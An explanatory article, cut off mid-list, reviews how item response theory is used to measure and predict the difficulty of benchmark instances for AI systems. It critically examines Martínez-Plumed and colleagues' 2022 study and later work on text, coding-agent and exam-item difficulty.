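# Predicting item response theory difficulty to explain AI system performance

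## How difficulty for AI systems is defined and measured

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for analysing tests. An IRT model estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of who answered which question correctly. AI researchers have borrowed these models, treating AI systems as the test-takers and benchmark problems as the questions. For difficulty prediction, researchers also train a second model to estimate a problem's difficulty from the problem itself, so that they can judge how hard a new problem is before any system has tried it.

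*When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, AAAI 2022) sets out the method to answer whether a system failed on an instance (one problem, such as one image to classify) because the instance was hard or for some other reason. If a classifier misreads a smudged digit that most other classifiers also misread, the failure is ordinary. If it misreads a clean digit that nearly every other classifier gets right, someone may have tampered with the image, or the classifier may have a fault that its overall error rate does not show.

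Answering the question takes a definition of "hard", and the one in the paper rests on what usually happens. Difficulty is a number h(x), attached to an instance x, that rises as the expected result of a customary system falls. To judge a candidate measure, draw two instances x₁ and x₂ and one system m at random, and write R(m, x) for the result of m on x. A good measure makes this quantity as large as possible:

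E[ h(x₁) < h(x₂) ⇒ R(m, x₁) > R(m, x₂) ]

In words, it is the chance that the system does better on the instance with the lower difficulty. If the arrow is read as strict logical implication, the statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a measure that gave every instance the same difficulty would score a perfect 1. The sensible reading is to count only pairs with different difficulties. Even then, a good measure will usually score well below 1 when results are either right or wrong, because a system often gets both instances right or both wrong.

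Difficulty in this sense is relative to the population that m comes from, and can change when that population does. With a population of humans, h measures what is hard for people, while with a population of AI systems it measures what is hard for AI. These can differ greatly. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, for example, is laborious for a person but trivial for a calculator. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use AI systems, partly for convenience, since developers usually try many techniques before they deploy one and can reuse the results of the discarded ones.

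The paper also sets three requirements for any method of calculating difficulty. First, it must use only the observable features of the instance, without comparing the instance to others. This excludes many measures of "instance hardness" for classifiers, which depend on how dense the neighbouring data points are and how much the classes overlap. Second, it must not depend on any one system, which excludes a classifier's confidence score. Third, it must apply in any area of AI, from image recognition to theorem proving. This excludes measures of visual clutter and readability formulas based on word and sentence length.

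### From a table of results to a difficulty score

The raw material is a response matrix, a table of systems against instances with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest measure that anyone can take from it is average error, the share of systems that fail the instance. IRT instead assumes that each system has an ability θ and that its chance of success on an instance follows a logistic curve:

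P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the instance, measured on the same scale as ability. A system whose ability equals b has an even chance of success. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If a = 2 and b = 3, systems of ability 2, 3 and 4 succeed with probabilities 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. If a is 0.5 instead, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, so results on the instance would give little evidence of which system was stronger.

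The 1PL model, also called the Rasch model, fixes *a* at 1 for every instance and fits only *b*. The 2PL model fits both. Neither model includes the third parameter, for lucky guesses, that is common in educational testing.

In practice, the systems' abilities are not known in advance. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes the usual solution, Birnbaum's method. The method starts with rough abilities, such as each system's number of correct answers. It fits the instance parameters as if those abilities were true, then refits the abilities as if the instance parameters were true, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilise.

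A small invented example shows what the fitting does. Suppose that a longer test has already placed five systems, A to E, at abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so that only the instance parameters remain to be found. (Five systems are too few for a real analysis, for which the usual advice is at least 10 to 20 responses per instance.)

| | A (−2) | B (−1) | C (0) | D (1) | E (2) | Average error | 1PL difficulty | 2PL difficulty | 2PL discrimination |
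|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.93 | −2.31 | 0.73 |
| Instance 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Instance 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.59 | −0.57 | −1.09 |

In the 1PL model, the maximum likelihood estimate of an instance's difficulty is the value of b at which the five predicted probabilities add up to the number of systems that succeeded. Two systems succeeded on instance 2, and b = 0.59 gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.17, 0.36, 0.60 and 0.80, which add up to 2. Instance 3 also has two successes, so it gets the same difficulty.

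The 2PL fit must also match the summed abilities of the systems that succeeded. This sum is 0 + 2 = 2 for instance 2 and −2 + 0 = −2 for instance 3. Because the sum depends on which systems succeeded, the 2PL fit distinguishes the two instances.

### Instances that stronger systems fail

Instance 3 has a negative discrimination, so abler systems are less likely to succeed on it. Such items are known as "abstruse" in the IRT literature. Instance 3's difficulty of −0.57 is therefore the ability *above* which a system is more likely to fail than to succeed, whereas the same value would normally indicate a fairly easy instance. Three of the five systems failed on instance 2 and three on instance 3, but sorting by 2PL difficulty would rank instance 3 as easier.

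In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues ran 128 classifiers on a toy dataset of 200 points, after deliberately adding noise to 10 per cent of them. Exactly those 20 noisy points had negative discrimination, meaning that better classifiers were more likely to get them wrong. One had a discrimination of −1.71 and a difficulty of −2.11, so all but the weakest classifiers were likely to get it wrong. A good classifier learns the real pattern and so disagrees with a wrong label, while a poor one may agree with it by accident.

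The same experiment included an artificial "optimal" classifier that always gives the recorded answer, yet many ordinary classifiers received higher ability estimates. The optimal classifier also reproduced the noisy labels, and those successes lowered its estimated ability under the IRT model. Removing the abstruse instances gave it the highest ability estimate.

A negative discrimination often indicates a bad instance, so benchmark builders can use it to find questions to check. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI, describes how Truong and colleagues (2025) searched nine benchmarks for questions whose results conflicted with the rest of the test. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Some had wrong answer keys, and others had graders that rejected a correct answer because of its formatting.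 But a question may also look suspicious because it requires a skill that the other questions don't. It can also be hard to estimate whether a discrimination is positive or negative. In *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), an analysis of 11 models on six benchmarks of embodied question answering, fitted discriminations ranged from −2.60 to 2.62. With only 11 models, one or two surprising answers can change a discrimination from positive to negative.

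To account for this problem, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) also computed average error and 2PL difficulty without the abstruse instances, which have negative slopes. They did not do the same for 1PL, which has no slope that can be negative. An instance with a wrong label therefore looks hard in a 1PL analysis.

### What item response theory adds to average error

Average error can be calculated without fitting a model. But Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, citing *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019), write that it can become very unstable if the population includes a system that fails easy instances and solves some hard ones. They write that IRT avoids this by "giving more relevance to conformant systems", meaning those that mostly succeed on easy instances and fail on hard ones.

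The claim is right for the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model. A system's estimated ability in this model depends on its score weighted by each instance's discrimination, so success on a highly discriminating instance raises the estimate a lot, while success on an abstruse instance, which has negative discrimination, lowers it. These ability estimates then affect the difficulty estimates, as the example showed.

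It does not hold for 1PL, at least when every system has attempted every instance. The proof takes a few lines. The fitted difficulty b of an instance has to satisfy

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) = number of systems that succeeded,

where the sum runs over all the systems. The left-hand side contains the same abilities for every instance, and it falls steadily as b rises. Two instances with equal numbers of successes must therefore get equal difficulties, and the one with fewer successes must get the higher difficulty. Which systems succeeded plays no part. Statisticians say that the total score is a *sufficient statistic*: it carries all the information that the data hold about the parameter. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the result for the total score of a system, and the argument is the same for an instance with the roles exchanged.

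When every system has a result for every instance, 1PL difficulty and average error rank the instances identically, so an erratic system disturbs both rankings in the same way. The paper recommends 1PL after finding that regression models predict it better than they predict average error, but that advantage can't come from a better ordering of the instances.

Compared with average error, 1PL changes the spacing between difficulties. In the simplified case where all systems have ability 0, an instance with average error e has a 1PL difficulty of ln(e / (1 − e)). Going from an average error of 0.01 to 0.05 then adds 1.65 to the difficulty, while going from 0.50 to 0.54 adds only 0.16. 1PL therefore spreads out the very easy and very hard instances, whose average errors are bunched near 0 and 1. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues find that the resulting difficulties more often have a single-peaked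 distribution, with fewer outliers. 1PL also places difficulty and ability on one scale, which makes it possible to predict a given system's chance of success from an instance's difficulty.

Because of the stretching, an instance that every system solves has no finite 1PL difficulty under maximum likelihood, and in practice the software returns some extreme number. The study discards instances outside the range from −6 to 6. It reports that this removes at most 0.5 per cent of instances for 1PL, though the labels on its plot of the distributions go as high as 3.36 per cent.

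Sufficiency also limits how finely 1PL can measure difficulty. With n systems there are n + 1 possible totals, so there are at most n + 1 distinct difficulties. This does not constrain the paper's image benchmark, which has results from 2,310 systems. For SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with results from 10 systems, 1PL can sort 872 instances into at most 11 difficulty levels.

### Results that are not simply right or wrong

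Three of the 18 benchmarks in the 2022 paper do not have right-or-wrong results. One requires a numerical prediction about patients with liver disorders (74 systems), and the other two are competitions, one for automated theorem provers (17 systems) and one for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems (16 systems). To convert these results to zeros and ones, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compare each result with "the median result for that item".

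Taken literally, this rule removes most of the variation in difficulty it is supposed to measure, because half the systems do better than the median on any item. In the liver data, barring ties, 37 of the 74 systems would succeed on any given patient. Every patient would then have an average error of 0.5 and, by the argument above, the same 1PL difficulty. The two competitions might keep some variation through ties. If 12 of 16 solvers run out of time on a problem, the median result is a time-out and only four solvers beat it. But a problem that all 16 solve in a second and one that all 16 solve in an hour would each have eight successes.

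The paper's results only partly fit this reading. Liver disorders and theorem proving are among the four benchmarks with the highest average difficulty, as expected if the conversion made half the systems fail on every instance, since most systems get most instances right on many of the other benchmarks. But the reported difficulties have a standard deviation of about 1, whereas the literal rule would give the liver data no spread. The researchers may have used a different threshold, such as one median for the whole benchmark, which would preserve the differences between items. The technical appendix, *Further Details on Predicting IRT Difficulty* (Martínez Plumed, Castellano Falcón and colleagues, 2022), explains how the researchers gathered the data for each benchmark and is the place to settle the question. Until then, the difficulties for these three benchmarks deserve less trust than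 those for the other 15, and the main paper's one-sentence rule is not a reliable method to copy.

*β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) models continuous results directly, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct class, instead of converting them to zeros and ones. It puts ability and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and, like 2PL, allows negative discrimination, which again picks out noisy instances. But because discrimination can be negative, a result near 1 could come from an able system on an ordinary instance or from a weak system on a difficult one. *β⁴-IRT* (2023) revises the model to address this ambiguity and concentrates on estimating discrimination, especially its sign. More recently, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) applied the idea to language models. Researchers can read a language model's probability of answering correctly directly or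 estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly. Fitting those probabilities gave reliable results with far fewer language models than fitting zeros and ones, which suggests that a threshold discards a lot of information.

### Instances that no system has tried

IRT meets two of the three requirements. Its difficulties don't depend on any single system, and it works wherever there is a table of results. It fails the requirement that difficulty be computable from the features of the instance, because it uses only the results. For an image of a handwritten 5, the input to an IRT model is a column of zeros and ones recording which systems classified the image correctly.

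An instance outside the table has no column, and so no difficulty. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 tutorial for researchers in natural language processing, treats this as a critical limitation for AI, because without a difficulty nobody can predict how a system will perform on the new instance. One could run the instance through every system in the original population, but that may be slow, and by the time a system is in use the others may no longer be available. Average error has the same limitation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues address it by training a regression model on instances whose difficulty they have already measured. The model then predicts the difficulty of a new instance from its features alone.

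## Training a model to predict difficulty, and checking it

For each benchmark, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues first collect results from at least ten systems with different architectures or techniques. They use only instances that the systems did not see in training, since a system may get a training instance right by having memorised the answer. They fit a difficulty for each instance, drop instances whose difficulty falls outside −6 to 6, and pair each remaining instance's features with its difficulty. For a handwritten digit, the pair might be the pixel values and a difficulty of −1.4. They then train a regression model, which outputs a number, to predict difficulty from the features.

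The researchers check the predictions with cross-validation. They split the instances into five parts, train the regression model on four and predict the difficulties in the fifth. They then compare each prediction with the difficulty fitted from systems' results. Each part serves once as the test, and the cycle runs twice. The test instances are new to the regression model, but they come from the same benchmark as the training instances.

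### Results on 18 benchmarks

The method needs each system's result on every instance, but most publications report only an overall score, which limited the choice of benchmarks. Ten of the 18 benchmarks involve images, three involve tables of medical or software data, two involve automated reasoning, two involve film reviews and one involves voice recordings. In 12 of the benchmarks, between 6 and 64 numerical features describe each instance. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and UMIST, the regression model receives raw pixels, and for IMDb and SST-2 it receives text.

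The researchers score the predictions by normalised error (nRMSE) and Spearman rank correlation. The nRMSE is the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the difficulties. Perfect predictions score 0, and a model that predicts the average difficulty for every instance scores about 1. Subtracting the square of nRMSE from 1 gives roughly the share of the variance in difficulty that the model explains, so an nRMSE of 0.5 corresponds to about 75 per cent. The Spearman correlation measures only how well the order matches. It is 1 if the predictions put the instances in the same order as the fitted difficulties, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

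The table shows results for 1PL difficulty. The results for the 12 feature-based benchmarks come from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The results for the other benchmarks come from whichever of three neural networks had the lowest error.

| Benchmark | Task | Instances | Systems | nRMSE | Rank correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 70,000 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 88% |
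| UMIST | Faces | 575 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 84% |
| pendigits | Pen-written digits | 10,992 | 455 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 75% |
| sat | Logical satisfiability | 452 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 70,000 | 449 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 65% |
| segment | Outdoor images | 9,901 | 2,310 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 63% |
| letter | Printed letters | 20,000 | 174 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 62% |
| japaneseVowels | Speaker recognition | 9,961 | 558 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 60% |
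| vehicle | Vehicle silhouettes | 846 | 847 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 58% |
| satimage | Satellite images | 6,430 | 203 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 42% |
| optdigits | Scanned digits | 5,620 | 305 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 34% |
| kc1 | Software defects | 2,110 | 213 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 33% |
| tptp | Theorem proving | 500 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 33% |
| diabetes | Diagnosis | 768 | 353 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 26% |
| liver-disorders | Liver disorder status | 345 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 12% |
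| IMDb | Film reviews | 872 | 12 | 1.48 | 0.18 | Below 0 |
| SST-2 | Film reviews | 872 | 10 | 1.50 | 0.01 | Below 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | 60,000 | 156 | 1.91 | 0.11 | Below 0 |

The figure of 2,310 systems for segment may be a slip, because the standard version of that dataset has 2,310 images.

Random forests had the lowest or joint-lowest error on all 12 feature-based benchmarks, compared with linear regression, nearest neighbours and boosted trees. Their success on sat, which had only 16 systems, suggests that the method can work with few systems.

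On CIFAR-10, all three networks had an nRMSE between 1.91 and 1.98 and a rank correlation of at most 0.12, even though the dataset has plenty of images and systems. The researchers found no easy explanation. They doubt that badly chosen training settings are to blame, since all three networks failed. Always predicting the average difficulty would have given an nRMSE of 1, and randomly shuffling the true difficulties would have given about 1.41. The networks' predictions must therefore have been far too spread out or centred in the wrong place, as well as badly ordered. That looks more like a fault in training or scaling than proof that pixels carry no information about difficulty.

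The two text benchmarks provide few texts for training and few systems for measuring difficulty. Suppose that 10 per cent of all comparable systems would fail one review and 20 per cent would fail another. In a sample of ten independent systems, the two reviews would be tied or in the wrong order more than a third of the time, and no regression model can predict that noise. The data may also contain an error, because SST-2 consists of single sentences, but its texts average 1,273 characters in the paper's table.

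### Good order, poor values

Liver-disorders has one of the highest rank correlations in the table, 0.89, but the predictions explain only about 12 per cent of the variance. A model can rank instances correctly even when its predicted values are far from the actual difficulties. For example, if five instances have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts −0.12, −0.06, 0, 0.06 and 0.12, the rank correlation is 1 but the nRMSE is 0.94.

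A random forest would not normally narrow the range of its predictions that much, since it is trained to reduce squared error. A few instances with extreme difficulties could produce the same mismatch, because large errors dominate squared error but hardly affect a rank correlation. The researchers also used a doubtful rule to convert results to right or wrong on three benchmarks, including liver-disorders, so neither figure deserves much weight.

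Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that their procedure gives "more than satisfactory results" on 15 of the 18 benchmarks. This is a fair description of how well it ranks instances, since all 15 have rank correlations of at least 0.65, but a generous one of how well it predicts the difficulty values themselves. The predictions explain more than half of the variance on nine benchmarks and between 12 and 42 per cent on six, and they are worse than a constant guess on the other three. A good ranking is enough to sort instances from easy to hard, but calculating a system's chance of success from the logistic curve requires accurate difficulty values.

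### Which measure of difficulty is easiest to predict

The researchers also trained random forests to predict other measures of difficulty on the 12 feature-based benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79 for 1PL, 0.76 for 2PL and 0.65 for average error. Without the abstruse instances, the correlation fell to 0.71 for 2PL and 0.62 for average error.

The gap between 1PL and average error is puzzling, because the two measures rank instances identically when every system has attempted every instance. Under the same condition, 1PL ability and success rate also rank systems identically. For example, *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on computer security, fitted a Rasch (1PL) model to 250 tasks that every agent had attempted four times, and the fitted abilities followed the agents' success rates.

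One possible cause is that 1PL spaces very easy and very hard instances more widely than average error does. Telling two very easy instances apart reduces a forest's error when it is trained on 1PL, but hardly at all when it is trained on average error. Rank correlation counts mistakes among easy instances as much as any others, and many of these benchmarks consist mostly of easy instances. Training on 1PL could therefore produce a better ranking even though both measures rank the instances in the same order.

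Removing extreme difficulties probably matters less, since it affects so few instances. The fitting could matter more, because the 1PL order would no longer match the order by average error if some results were missing or the software stopped before its estimates had settled.

The reported figures also show signs of a mistake. On optdigits, the rank correlation is 0.65 for 1PL and −0.02 for average error, a difference too large to attribute confidently to spacing. Without that benchmark, the gap between the two measures' mean correlations shrinks from 0.15 to 0.11. Removing abstruse instances lowers the correlation for average error by exactly 0.03 on all 12 benchmarks, and the figures for 2PL without abstruse instances equal those for average error on seven of the 12. Separately trained models are unlikely to produce such regular results, so a copying or calculation error seems likely.

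A simple experiment could separate these explanations by training the same forest, on the same instances, to predict average error, the log-odds of average error, and 1PL difficulty. If the log-odds did as well as 1PL, the advantage would come from the spacing, and nobody would need to fit an IRT model to get it.

The case for 1PL over 2PL has some independent support. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted IRT models to the results of 172 language models on 22 datasets. Adding a discrimination parameter to 1PL, or both discrimination and guessing parameters, did not improve predictions of which questions a language model would answer correctly.

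### Predicting difficulty from text

Later researchers extended the idea of learning difficulty from features to new material. Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity*, applied it to whole datasets. They estimated the difficulty of 509 datasets from the results of 95 classifiers, then trained a regression model to predict a new dataset's difficulty from measures of its complexity. But most of the later work concerns text, where the 2022 method failed.

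Byrd and Srivastava (2022), in *Predicting Difficulty and Discrimination of Natural Language Questions*, used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They trained 148 copies of one question-answering network, DFGN, on varying amounts of data to get a population of systems. They trained a regression model on 2,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000. It explained 17 per cent of the variance in 1PL difficulty and 13 per cent of the variance in 2PL discrimination. Features designed with human readers in mind, such as word length and readability, explained at most 8 per cent of the variance in difficulty. All 148 systems share an architecture, so the difficulty scores measure what is difficult for DFGN, which is known to be weak at arithmetic.

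Readability formulas miss much of what makes a question difficult. In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2024) had GPT-4 rate each text on 11 features, including negation, vocabulary, uncertainty and reasoning, then used a random forest to predict average error from the ratings. On a task about who knows or believes what, the ratings explained 90 per cent of the variance, while readability formulas explained none. On law-school admission questions, neither did better than a constant guess.

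Repeated questions may explain the strong results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, where 68 to 83 per cent of the variance was explained in four subjects. Those subjects have only about 400 test questions between them, but the paper describes every task as having more than 1,000 instances. If the extra instances are copies or variants, a random split would put versions of the same question in both the training and the test data. The forest could then recognise a question instead of estimating its difficulty. Readability formulas did about as well in all four subjects, as one would expect if any distinctive description of a question were enough to identify it.

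Truong and colleagues used embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text, instead of ratings. They fed each question to Llama-3-8B and trained a linear model to predict its Rasch difficulty from the 4,096 numbers it produced. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ordinary Rasch difficulties, fitted from language models' answers, gave an average AUC of 0.83 on held-out answers, and difficulties predicted from text came close to that across the 22 datasets. This result for text is much better than the 2022 study's, but AUC is a more forgiving measure than nRMSE because it depends on the language models' abilities as well as on the questions, and takes into account only the order of the probabilities.

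### Tasks for coding agents

Predicting difficulty is more useful when each test is expensive. Running one AI agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs several hundred dollars. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of tasks from this and three other coding benchmarks. As in the 2022 study, they first fitted the difficulties, then trained a regression model to predict them from embeddings and a language model's ratings of each task. They found that this worked better than estimating everything at once, as Truong and colleagues had done.

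| Benchmark | AUC from each agent's average success rate | AUC with predicted difficulty | AUC with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The last column is an upper limit because its difficulties come from data that include the test results. Predicted difficulty closes 54 per cent of the distance to that limit on SWE-bench Verified and 30 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When the researchers trained on three benchmarks and tested on a fourth, the best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, against upper limits of about 0.91. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

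The regression model also used features drawn from the reference solution and the tests that check an agent's work, which a benchmark designer has but a person with an unsolved software problem does not. With ratings of the problem statement alone, the AUC fell to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.710 on GSO. The GSO result was slightly below the AUC obtained from the agents' average success rates.

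### Difficulty for human test-takers

Exam designers want to predict how hard a question will be for people, and several recent studies have tested whether language models can estimate this. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 language models' estimates of question difficulty with real students' results on medical, English-language and college-admission exams. The average rank correlation was 0.28. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, less than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) likewise found only weak correlations when researchers asked language models what percentage of American pupils would solve a maths problem.

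Stronger language models tend to underestimate how hard a question is for people. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked language models to sort reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. Without examples, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled only 5 per cent of them as hard. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on about 1,000 questions with known difficulty levels, did best.

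Other studies that trained on real difficulties also did better than direct prompting. *Prediction of Item Difficulty for Reading Comprehension Items* (Kapoor, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reached a correlation of 0.77 on 1,076 school reading questions. Some of that correlation comes from the pupils' grade, which was one of the features and also helped set the difficulty scale. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026), a version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned to simulate test-takers' answers reached 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the better of two regression models.

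However, a model trained to predict difficulty for people cannot replace one trained on AI results. Li and colleagues also fitted a Rasch model to the language models' answers, and the resulting difficulties had rank correlations of only 0.13 to 0.39 with difficulty for students. Among the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, more than 90 per cent of the language models answered seven in ten correctly.

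## Using predicted difficulty to explain successes and failures

### What makes an instance hard

A trained difficulty model can show which features are associated with difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues demonstrate this on the letter benchmark, which describes each image of a printed letter by 16 numerical features. They compared how much each feature mattered in two random forests, one trained to predict difficulty and the other to recognise the letter.

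By far the most important feature for difficulty is y.ege, a count of edges. An edge count also comes first for recognition, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. Its text names y.ege, while the labels on its plot show x.ege, the matching count in the other direction. The clearest contrast is in the total number of inked pixels, which ranks third for difficulty and only thirteenth for recognition, if the plots list features in order of importance, as they appear to. That is plausible, since the amount of ink does little to identify a letter, but very heavy or faint print may be hard to read whatever the letter is. The researchers suggest a similar split for photographs of faces, where an odd pose makes a face harder to recognise without helping to identify the person.

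Researchers can also use the difficulty model to explore "what if" questions by changing one feature of an image and seeing how the predicted difficulty changes. But the result reflects correlations in the training data, which may not be causal. Suppose that ornate typefaces have both many edges and thin strokes, and that classifiers fail on them because of the thin strokes. The forest may still rely on the edge count, because the two features occur together. Lowering the edge count would then lower the predicted difficulty, but redrawing the letter with fewer edges and equally thin strokes would not help any classifier. The altered features also may not describe a possible image, since all 16 are computed from the same pixels and rarely change one at a time. To find a cause, researchers would have to edit the image itself and run classifiers on the result.

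Difficulty can also explain why a system does worse on some groups of instances. On MNIST, each digit's average predicted difficulty closely matches its average observed difficulty, which is fitted from systems' recorded results. Ones and zeros are the easiest digits and fives the hardest. *Further Details on Examining Adversarial Evaluation* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) ranks the classes of two other image benchmarks by average error. In Fashion-MNIST, trousers are the easiest class and shirts the hardest, probably because shirts resemble pullovers, coats and T-shirts. In CIFAR-10, ships are the easiest class and cats the hardest, and vehicles are generally easier than animals.

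### Comparing systems at each level of difficulty

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can fail on different instances. A system characteristic curve helps to show this by plotting one system's accuracy against instance difficulty. Each point represents a bin of instances of similar difficulty, with their average difficulty on the horizontal axis and the system's accuracy on the vertical axis. Wide bins hide detail, but narrow bins hold too few instances for a reliable estimate of accuracy. In a bin of 100 instances, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

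If the 1PL model were exactly right, every system would have the same S-shaped curve, shifted further right for more able systems, and no two curves would cross. Real curves do cross, so they contain information that a single ability score leaves out.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted accuracy against difficulty for ten classifiers on the letter dataset. A random forest was the most accurate at every difficulty. Several others, including a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine, did well on easy letters but became less accurate at different rates as difficulty increased. The support vector machine's curve crossed that of JRip, a program that learns classification rules, so which of the two is more accurate depends on how hard the letters are.

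The researchers drew these curves twice, once using observed difficulty for 70 per cent of the letters and once using predicted difficulty for the other 30 per cent. The two sets of curves agree for easy letters but not for hard ones. In the second set, three classifiers become more accurate as predicted difficulty rises. The researchers attribute the disagreement to overfitting, in which a classifier learns details of its training data that do not carry over to new data. However, the two plots differ in both the letters and the type of difficulty. Some letters with high predicted difficulty are actually easy, and these could raise accuracy at the hard end of the curves. Every letter in the benchmark has an observed difficulty, so plotting accuracy on the 30 per cent against observed difficulty would show which explanation is right.

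The researchers also used the curves to study progress on CIFAR-10, comparing six neural networks from 2012 to 2019. AlexNet and GoogLeNet have similar average accuracy, but GoogLeNet does better on hard images. The next networks improved more evenly across the range of difficulty. Of the two latest, DenseNet is very reliable on easy images and poor on hard ones, while EfficientNet has the flattest curve of all six. The researchers ask whether the field should prefer systems that almost never fail on easy instances, even if their accuracy falls sharply on harder ones. An advantage of such systems is that users can tell in advance where they are likely to fail.

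These curves mean little if they use predicted difficulty, because difficulty prediction failed on CIFAR-10. The paper calls them "empirical" without saying which kind of difficulty they use, but observed difficulty is more likely. The predictions ordered the images almost randomly, so using them would have given every bin a similar mix of easy and hard images and made all six curves nearly flat. Someone should be able to check this with the published code and data. If the curves use observed difficulty, the comparison shows the value of measuring difficulty but doesn't test prediction.

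### Expected accuracy on a new batch

Difficulty also helps estimate how well a system will do on instances it has not yet tried. For example, if half the digits in a new batch are fives or eights, accuracy should be lower than on an ordinary batch, and the logistic formula estimates how much lower.

Calculating expected accuracy on a batch requires averaging the probabilities of success, not the difficulties. Suppose that, under a 1PL model, a system with an ability of 1 attempts two instances with difficulties of −3 and 3. Its probabilities of success are 0.98 and 0.12, so its expected accuracy is 0.55. Putting the average difficulty of 0 into the formula instead gives 0.73, which is much too high.

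The mistake can also lead to the wrong choice of system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues advise users with a new dataset to calculate its average difficulty and choose the system that does best in that range. Suppose that system A has an accuracy of 99 per cent at difficulty −3, 75 per cent at 0 and 5 per cent at 3, while system B has 80, 70 and 60 per cent. If half the dataset's items have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, the average is 0 and a user following the advice would choose A. But A's expected accuracy is 52 per cent and B's is 70 per cent. The advice works when one system is better at every difficulty, but the user could then choose that system without calculating the dataset's difficulty.

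A correct method follows from a formula in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), by Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo:

overall accuracy = Σ p(h) × R(h)

Here p(h) is the share of instances with difficulty h, R(h) is the system's accuracy on them, and the sum runs over all difficulty levels. R(h) can come from a characteristic curve, so the system need not follow the logistic formula. The method assumes that the instances at each difficulty level are of the same kind in the new batch as in the old one.

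Errors in predicted difficulty cause a similar problem even for a single instance. If an instance has a predicted difficulty of −3 but its true difficulty is equally likely to be −5 or −1, a system of ability 1 has a 94 per cent chance of success. Treating the prediction as exact gives 98 per cent, which understates the risk of failure more than threefold.

### When results and difficulty disagree

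If a good system fails on easy instances, something other than difficulty may be responsible. Observed difficulty is enough to look for such cases among instances that other systems have already tried. Cardoso, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-by-Example Based on Item Response Theory*, fitted an IRT model to results on four datasets, covering credit risk, sonar signals, software defects and heart disease. They found that 83.8 per cent of a random forest's errors fell on instances where the IRT model rated the forest as unreliable. But they fitted the model largely to results from 120 other random forests. Random forests often make errors on the same instances, so much of the agreement was to be expected.

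For new instances, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose an alarm that uses predicted difficulty. It compares a system's accuracy on a batch with the accuracy that the batch's difficulty would lead one to expect, and goes off if the two differ significantly. They tried the idea on 1,000 MNIST digits, using a ResNet50 classifier trained on other MNIST images, and altered the digits in three ways:

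- They made adversarial versions, with changes designed to make the classifier fail.
- They added watermarks that give away the correct answer. A system that relies on such a cue shows a "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.
- They blurred the digits to three degrees.

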